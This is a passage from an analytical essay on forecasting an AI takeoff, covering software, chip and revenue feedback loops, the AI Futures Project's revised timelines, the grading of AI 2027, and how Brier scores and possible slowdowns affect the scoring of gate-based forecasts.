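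The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The 2024 acceleration may therefore have been narrow in the same way as the later one at Anthropic.

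The dates also fit poorly with the explanation that reasoning models sped up progress. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, after the estimated interval for the bend in Epoch's index had ended. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes the same problem with the time horizon, where a faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024 and includes several models that do not reason in writing.

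Part of the mismatch could come from the method. Epoch's two lines have to meet, so the fit can only represent a sudden jump as an earlier bend. Scores jumped this way in September 2024, when o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous leader, or more than five months of progress even at the new rate. But models without reasoning had also started improving faster. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release and by about 11 points in the year after that. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that others spent the first year catching up. Still, it looks as though human researchers found more than one way to speed up progress.

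If takeoff is defined as a doubling of the pace of progress, one nearly began in 2024. But the acceleration has not compounded. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have improved at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

A speed-up of this kind can still ruin a forecast of the gate. At 8.3 points a year from April 2024, the best score would have reached Claude Fable 5's level in about the middle of 2028, but it got there in June 2026. A forecast of the gate based on that score and the old trend would have been two years late, because of progress that had nothing to do with the gate.

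### Chips, factories and sales

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in AI development. In the software loop, AI improves the software of its successors. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, which can train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, it helps produce more chips. They expect AI to take over the software loop first and the chip production loop last. The software loop also has the shortest delays, since a company only has to train a new model. Chip production has the longest, because someone has to build new factories.

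*Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that if the software loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion alone, one could still follow once AI also improves chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production. The lag after the gate would then last until AI could speed up chip design or factory building, and a test of its skill at AI research would do little to predict when that would happen.

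Hardware already contributes to progress without automated researchers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Many takeoff models measure hardware by raw computing power, so they would miss much of this gain.

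In another feedback loop, revenue from AI pays for more chips. AI chip production roughly doubles each year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. A chip costs about $2 an hour to run, and if it could do the work of a human knowledge worker, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for far more chips. AI could drive this loop by doing ordinary office work well, even if it were poor at AI research.

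The loop may have started on a small scale. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the recent increase came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year. Todd notes that Anthropic may slow to the rest of the industry's pace once it can no longer take customers from OpenAI.

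Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett go further in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an Epoch AI essay. They argue that research and development explains only a modest part of past productivity growth and capital investment explains much of the rest, so automating ordinary work across the economy should matter more than automating research. They also argue that research jobs require such a wide range of skills that by the time AI could do all of that work, it could also do a large share of other jobs. Broad automation would then already be raising output and paying for more chips.

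Their first argument is about economic output, and it applies poorly to a takeoff in AI capabilities because AI research could be a tiny part of the economy and still determine how fast AI improves. Their argument about breadth is more relevant, and it agrees with Greenblatt's view that a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to match the best experts at nearly everything. But AI research takes place mostly on computers, and AI companies have a strong incentive to train their models for it, so AI might master it well before it could run a hospital or a building site. The gate would then come before most of the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett have in mind.

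### When takeoff needs several developments

The same loops can also delay a takeoff. Suppose that it cannot start until AI has automated software research, chip design and chip production, that each of these has a mean wait of three years with a constant chance of arriving, and that they are independent. While all three are outstanding, the average wait for one of them is one year. The wait for the next is then 1.5 years, and the wait for the last is three years:

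expected wait = 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5 years

A forecaster who considered only software research would expect takeoff in three years. If AI automated software research tomorrow, the expected wait for both of the other two would still be 4.5 years, and the standard deviation would fall only from 3.5 years to about 3.4. Passing the gate would be a major event, but it would barely reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about the date of takeoff.

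A takeoff that strictly needs all three loops is an extreme case, because a software loop slightly below its threshold needs only a little help from better chips. The weaker the software loop, the closer reality comes to the calculation above. A takeoff that needed all three loops would also involve more organisations, so a forecaster would have to follow the progress of chip makers and factory builders as well as a few AI companies. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full explosion to spread across many countries and industries.

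### Shared chips, money and staff

Both calculations assume that each development arrives independently of the others, which is clearly wrong because the routes use the same chips, investors and researchers.

Competition for scarce inputs slows the routes down. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If supply cannot keep up, prices rise for everyone. Todd reports that the price of compute had historically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in 2026. Suppose the two other routes to takeoff take enough chips and staff from the gate route to cut its rate from 0.15 to 0.10. The combined rate is then 0.25, and the expected wait is four years instead of 3.3. The other routes still shorten the wait,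 but they would make no difference if they cut the gate route's rate by as much as they added to the combined rate.

Extra routes cannot protect the forecast against conditions that slow every route at once. If an investment boom that multiplies every rate by 1.5 and a slump that halves every rate are equally likely, the expected wait is 8.9 years with the gate route alone and 4.4 years with all three. The extra routes still halve the wait, but a slump would slow them all. A forecaster who treats the three routes as independent will be too confident that at least one of them succeeds soon.

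Progress on one route can also speed up the others. A company can spend revenue from office work on chips for AI research, and a better model may be useful for research, chip design and sales at once. In the extreme case, one advance opens every route together. If takeoff needs only one route, the others don't shorten the wait, which goes back to 6.7 years. If takeoff needs all three, the wait falls from 5.5 years to three. When the routes are this dependent on each other, both calculations return to a forecast based on one gate.

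### Whether the software loop outruns everything else

Someone who relies on a single gate can accept that other routes exist but argue that they are too slow to matter. On this view, once AI can run the software loop without people, that loop would improve AI so quickly that progress from chips and sales would add little by comparison.

Whether this is true depends on r, the returns to research. The table compares the core feedback model's times for ten doublings of software efficiency, the first of which takes six months, with chip production that doubles every year.

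| r | Time for software to improve about 1,000-fold | Growth in yearly chip production over that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.3 years | about 5,000-fold |
| 1.0 | 5 years | 32-fold |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 9-fold |
| 2.0 | 1.7 years | 3-fold |

If r is 2, the software loop does outrun everything else, as the reply claims, and a forecaster can ignore chips after the gate. If r is 0.8, chip production grows more than software does, and most of the later progress comes from what the single-gate forecast leaves out. This comparison is rough because the core model keeps the number of chips fixed, while extra chips would also speed up software research. Nobody knows whether chip production could keep doubling for 12 years. But published estimates of r cover nearly this whole range, so the reply still depends on a guess about r.

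If self-improvement does outrun everything else, it would also widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, as Ord points out. At 14 points a year, a four-month lead is about 5 points on Epoch's index. At ten times that pace, it would be 47 points, more than the whole increase from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Because rivals can catch up within months, the date the gating capability arrives depends less on any one company, but their ability to catch up might not limit what the first company to reach it could do afterwards.

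A fast software loop also doesn't shorten the period before AI reaches the gating capability, which is most of the wait. The speed-up of 2024 brought today's models forward by about two years, and sales now pay for much larger stocks of chips. In spring 2026, Todd thought existing trends alone would probably lead to something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two. Even if only automated research can start a takeoff, forecasting its date requires predicting how quickly the other routes will make AI capable of automating research.

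## How forecasts based on gates have been scored and revised

Researchers have named gates for AI since the 1950s, and AI has passed some of them. More recent forecasters have published dates, graded their own predictions and publicly revised their views. Their record is the most direct evidence of how well this kind of forecasting works.

### Chess and language

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Simon and Newell also predicted that year that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later. It won mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second on chips built for chess, a skill that was no use for anything else.

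From the 1980s, researchers called some problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving one would require a machine with general human intelligence. Understanding ordinary language was a standard example. By 2023 GPT-4 could summarise, translate and answer questions about almost any text, yet Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts its time horizon at only four minutes. Someone who still believes that understanding language is a gate to takeoff can say that GPT-4 did not really understand it, or that takeoff is on its way, since today's coding agents grew out of such models. Nobody had specified a test for understanding, or a lag between passing it and takeoff, that could settle the matter.

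The people who proposed these gates were predicting general intelligence, and did not say that progress would then speed up. The record is also one-sided, because no takeoff has happened yet. Every gate that AI has already passed must therefore count as a failure, and any true gate must still lie ahead. These failures are weak evidence about whether automated research is a real gate, but they do show that leading experts can be confidently wrong about what a capability will bring.

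Defenders of the research gate say it differs from chess because AI that is better at research can help build its successor, which a better chess program cannot do. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, adds that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The difference is real and answers the comparison with chess, but it does not give a date for takeoff, because the strength of the feedback is still unknown and the paper itself calls the evidence preliminary.

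### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its gate forecast in public more often than any other group. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the AI 2027 scenario, which came out in April 2025. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures they expected.

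| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

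In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which gave a median date for full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. The group wrote that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. Lifland's median moved by only about two years, because he had already added more than a year to the old model's output to allow for unknown mistakes.

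The April 2026 revision moved in the opposite direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mainly to new measurements. METR had updated its test suite, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and the forecasters cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That reduction is about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. His forecast shifted by roughly a year and a half in total, so about a third of the shift may have come from a new judgement about which time horizon corresponds to the gate, even though the gate's definition stayed the same.

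Revising a forecast in both directions is not a fault in itself, because a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. The size of the revisions is more worrying. Kokotajlo's date moved about two years closer in the seven months between January and August 2026.

In August, Lifland and colleagues had also given 80% ranges for when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Almost any date in the next two decades would fall within Halstead's and Lifland's ranges, so the Automated Coder's arrival could hardly prove either range wrong.

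### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario contains more predictions to check than a single date does. Early in 2026 the group published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, which compares each measure's actual progress with the progress predicted in the scenario. In aggregate, the measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

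The grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group first averaged within categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The group also thought most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were right, but the group had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, and the real lead was at most two months.

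Second Thoughts objected that most of the 65% came from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that uplift, which matters most for a feedback loop, was only 17% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it is a poor substitute for uplift in a forecast about research.

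In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. At that pace the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The new estimate is not strictly comparable with the old one, because the group dropped some predictions that had passed their dates and began to estimate public and internal uplift separately. The group also recorded a clear miss. AI 2027 predicted that the Chinese government would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and there was no sign that it had.

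By November the group was saying that AI-driven acceleration, which had been far behind the scenario, was five months ahead of it. The comparison uses the 1.7-fold multiplier that METR's estimates imply for Anthropic. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one, and the same calculation would then give a multiplier of only 1.24. So part of the swing since early 2026 could come from the difference between two uncertain estimates of uplift.

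### From dating the gate to extending the acceleration

The November forecast rests on different reasoning from the earlier ones. In April the group had estimated when AI would reach a given skill at coding and then worked out how much that would speed up research. In November Lifland and colleagues started from a speed-up that METR had already measured and asked when it would lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher. They name METR's report as the largest single influence on their new dates.

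The simplest of the group's methods assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation, and gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research led by AI gives late 2027. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

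The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date, February 2027, but only when the forecasters keep just the simulations that match METR's finding. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The remaining simulations are therefore unusual, and AI in them typically already has the research taste of a median human researcher. The dates become later if the simulations must also show an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

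A result that surprising is also evidence that something is wrong with the model. Suppose, as an illustration, that a forecaster had given the model a 90% chance of being broadly right, and thought that if it was wrong, an acceleration this large had a 20% chance. The probability that the model is wrong then rises from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.04) ≈ 36%

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. If it came from something the model leaves out, such as a late switch to reinforcement learning, the surviving runs match the data for the wrong reason, and their dates are of little use as forecasts.

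The rest of the forecast does not depend on the model. Most of the simple methods extend recent trends, so the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not show that the group's account of the feedback loop was right.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's finding moved him strongly towards expecting full automation soon, because AI is already speeding up research more than he had expected. It moved him only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating after that until it reaches superintelligence. A forecaster could be right about one prediction and wrong about the other, so each needs its own score.

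### What other forecasters expect

Surveys of researchers have given much later dates, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median date was 2047. The median date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, though the two ought to be nearly the same event. The answers also changed depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. The AI Futures Project concludes that most of the experts have not thought much about the question, and the 69-year gap supports that.

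Forecasts based on the computing power of the human brain have a mixed record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. According to a retrospective quoted by a reader of the AI 2027 grading, Cotra predicted spending and chip prices well but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when it was closer to 200%. That error alone was enough to spoil the forecast, because over five years efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

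People close to the AI companies have much shorter timelines. In *Import AI 455*, Clark gave a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He did not expect it in 2026. He argues that AI research is mostly methodical engineering, which AI already does well, and that it rarely needs radical new ideas. But his own evidence shows that AI still does worse than human experts at some of this work. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI agents can improve small language models by further training, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for models that human experts had trained.

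In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and in the Redwood Research post he called such guesses unstable. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, but the 1.24 implied by a 1.3-fold overall pace is inside it. Mowshowitz thinks the surprise was avoidable, since six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

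The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) revised his forecast the most, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November he expected it by 2030. Progress in mathematics persuaded him as much as METR's work did. AI systems have solved famous problems by persistently combining known ideas, but they have not shown that they can ask deep new questions. Patel argues that this skill is even more useful in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a method works and care little about theory. He doesn't account for how difficult it is to check results in AI research. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, whereas a company may need a large training run to find out whether a new method works at scale.

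Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, had long argued for a slow takeoff. Speaking for himself, he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, describes this as an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think in terms of years. His forecast has a deadline but no numerical probability, so nobody can score it.

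The November forecasts are not independent, because Patel, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all cite the same METR report. An error in that report would affect all their forecasts, and most of its evidence is secret. Not everyone who accepted its findings moved as far. Mowshowitz gave a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

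### What would count as a fair test

Testing a forecast based on a gate requires defining the gate before AI reaches it. Cotra did this on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, when she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She defined that as the point where firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, which leaves little room to change the criterion later. FutureSearch has preserved its own record by keeping *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) online as first published.

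The forecaster also has to give probabilities for the lag. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would within three. Those probabilities can still be scored even if the Automated Coder arrives years later than he expects.

Waiting for the gate to be reached and the lag to pass could take a decade, so a good test includes a prediction about the speed-up before the gate. Greenblatt's range for 2026 is one such prediction, and an earlier post, *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI*, made another. It argued that AIs able to complete self-contained eight-hour engineering tasks in AI research would probably not speed up progress enough to shorten timelines much. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and the measured doubling at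 Anthropic came later that year. This counts somewhat against the post's argument, though METR's tasks are not the ones its author had in mind.

Finally, forecasters should compare the gate forecast with one that ignores gates and extends the trend. Cotra's forecast for Epoch's capabilities index is close to this. When she made it, the best score was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. She predicted 169 for the end of 2026. If takeoff follows the gate, scores should later rise far above such a trend line, but if they stay near it, including the gate did not improve the forecast.

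The rival forecast has to use a suitable measure, though. Only weeks after making her predictions, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She had predicted that the time horizon would rise from just under five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Recent accelerations have been clearest in programming and mathematics, so a comparison restricted to those subjects would favour the gate forecast and might miss a lack of progress elsewhere.

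### Scoring the probabilities

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and another gives 20%. They score 0.09 and 0.64 if it arrives by then, and 0.49 and 0.04 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

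The table applies the formula to published forecasts.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Greenblatt: full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 | just under 30% | about 0.49 | about 0.09 |
| Clark: AI that could plausibly build its successor alone by the end of 2028 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

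Greenblatt's and Clark's forecasts could both score well even though they seem to disagree, because they are about different events. If an AI system could build its successor alone in 2028, but only at half the speed of a company with human researchers, Clark's event would have happened and Greenblatt's probably would not have. Clark's forecast would then score 0.16 and Greenblatt's about 0.09.

One event is also far too little to judge a forecaster by. Suppose that someone says 70% for events that really have an even chance. On average they score 0.29, only 0.04 worse than someone who says 50%. The difference on a single question is either 0.16 in their favour or 0.24 against them, a standard deviation of 0.20. For the average difference to reach twice its standard error, they would need

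(2 × 0.20 / 0.04)² = 100 independent questions

AI will pass a given gate only once, which gives forecasters one result to score. They can get more by predicting intermediate results, such as the next year's uplift, revenue and benchmark scores, although these are not independent of one another. In her forecasts for 2025, for example, Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and underestimated revenue, whereas people are usually assumed to underestimate test scores and overestimate practical usefulness.

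### Who decides whether AI has passed the gate

Scoring a forecast requires someone to decide what happened, which can be difficult even for a simple number. Cotra predicted that the leading companies' annualised revenue would reach $17 billion in December 2025, and the survey's organisers put the result at $30.5 billion. But she had applied a growth factor to the organisers' 2024 baseline of $4.5 billion, and a friend of hers thought the true baseline was about $6.4 billion. With that baseline, the same growth factor would have given $24 billion, a much smaller error.

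Forecasts about research milestones are even harder to score. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, but FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that the announcement met the milestone, because the criteria called for an "autonomous" system. The text around this estimate reads as if software wrote it, so the estimate is weak evidence of what experts think, but it is still unclear whether the announcement meets the criteria. A forecaster who had given an 80% chance that OpenAI would have its intern by September would get a Brier score of 0.04 if a judge accepted OpenAI's claim and 0.64 if the judge rejected it, even if everyone agreed about what the system can do.

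Cotra's test avoids vague words, but no company will fire all its researchers to run it, so judges would have to estimate the result. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration. No single benchmark could define that acceleration well enough, so the question relied on how an imaginary panel of experts would judge the economic value of different models.

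Often only the companies themselves can judge whether a gate has been crossed. Google DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached, and FutureSearch gives a 31% chance that the company will report crossing one by the end of 2027. That forecast depends on what the company discloses as well as on what its AI can do. METR's complaint that Anthropic's public risk report understated the company's acceleration shows that disclosures and capabilities can differ.

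A few company forecasts will soon test this. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt made the forecast more precise and explained why he doubted it. Without a more precise version like his, people could end up arguing over the claim as they did over Claude Opus 4.5.

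### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

If companies or governments deliberately slow AI development, a gating capability that arrives later than forecast no longer shows that the forecaster misjudged the technology. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic's call for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on the subject by early December, with proposals for legislation.

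The AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for a slowdown, and some of its forecasters had made different assumptions. Since August it has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the technical claim clearer but harder to score, because if a pause comes, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong. A reader who wants a date for planning also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much it would change the forecast. For example, if the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%.

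Discarding the void cases can also mislead, because a pause is most likely when AI seems close to the gate. Suppose that in 60 of 100 possible versions of 2027, AI would pass the gate if nobody intervened, so the correct forecast is 60%. Warning signs then lead governments to impose a pause in half of those 60 versions and in none of the others. AI passes the gate in only 30 of the 70 versions without a pause, or 43%. Scored on those 70, the correct forecast of 60% would get an average Brier score of 0.27, while a forecast of 43% would get 0.24 and look better.

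Lifland and colleagues exclude only a "substantial" slowdown, so a partial one would also make their forecast hard to score. A company might stop one training run for a few weeks, or move staff from building models to securing them. If the gate then arrived six months late, forecasters and critics could disagree about whether the slowdown or a bad forecast was to blame. Regular measurements of the pace of progress would help to settle this. OpenAI has published measurements over time of how well its base models predict text, and suggested using them to pace frontier development. A drop in the rate of improvement would support the forecaster if it came soon after a pause began, but the critic if it came months earlier.
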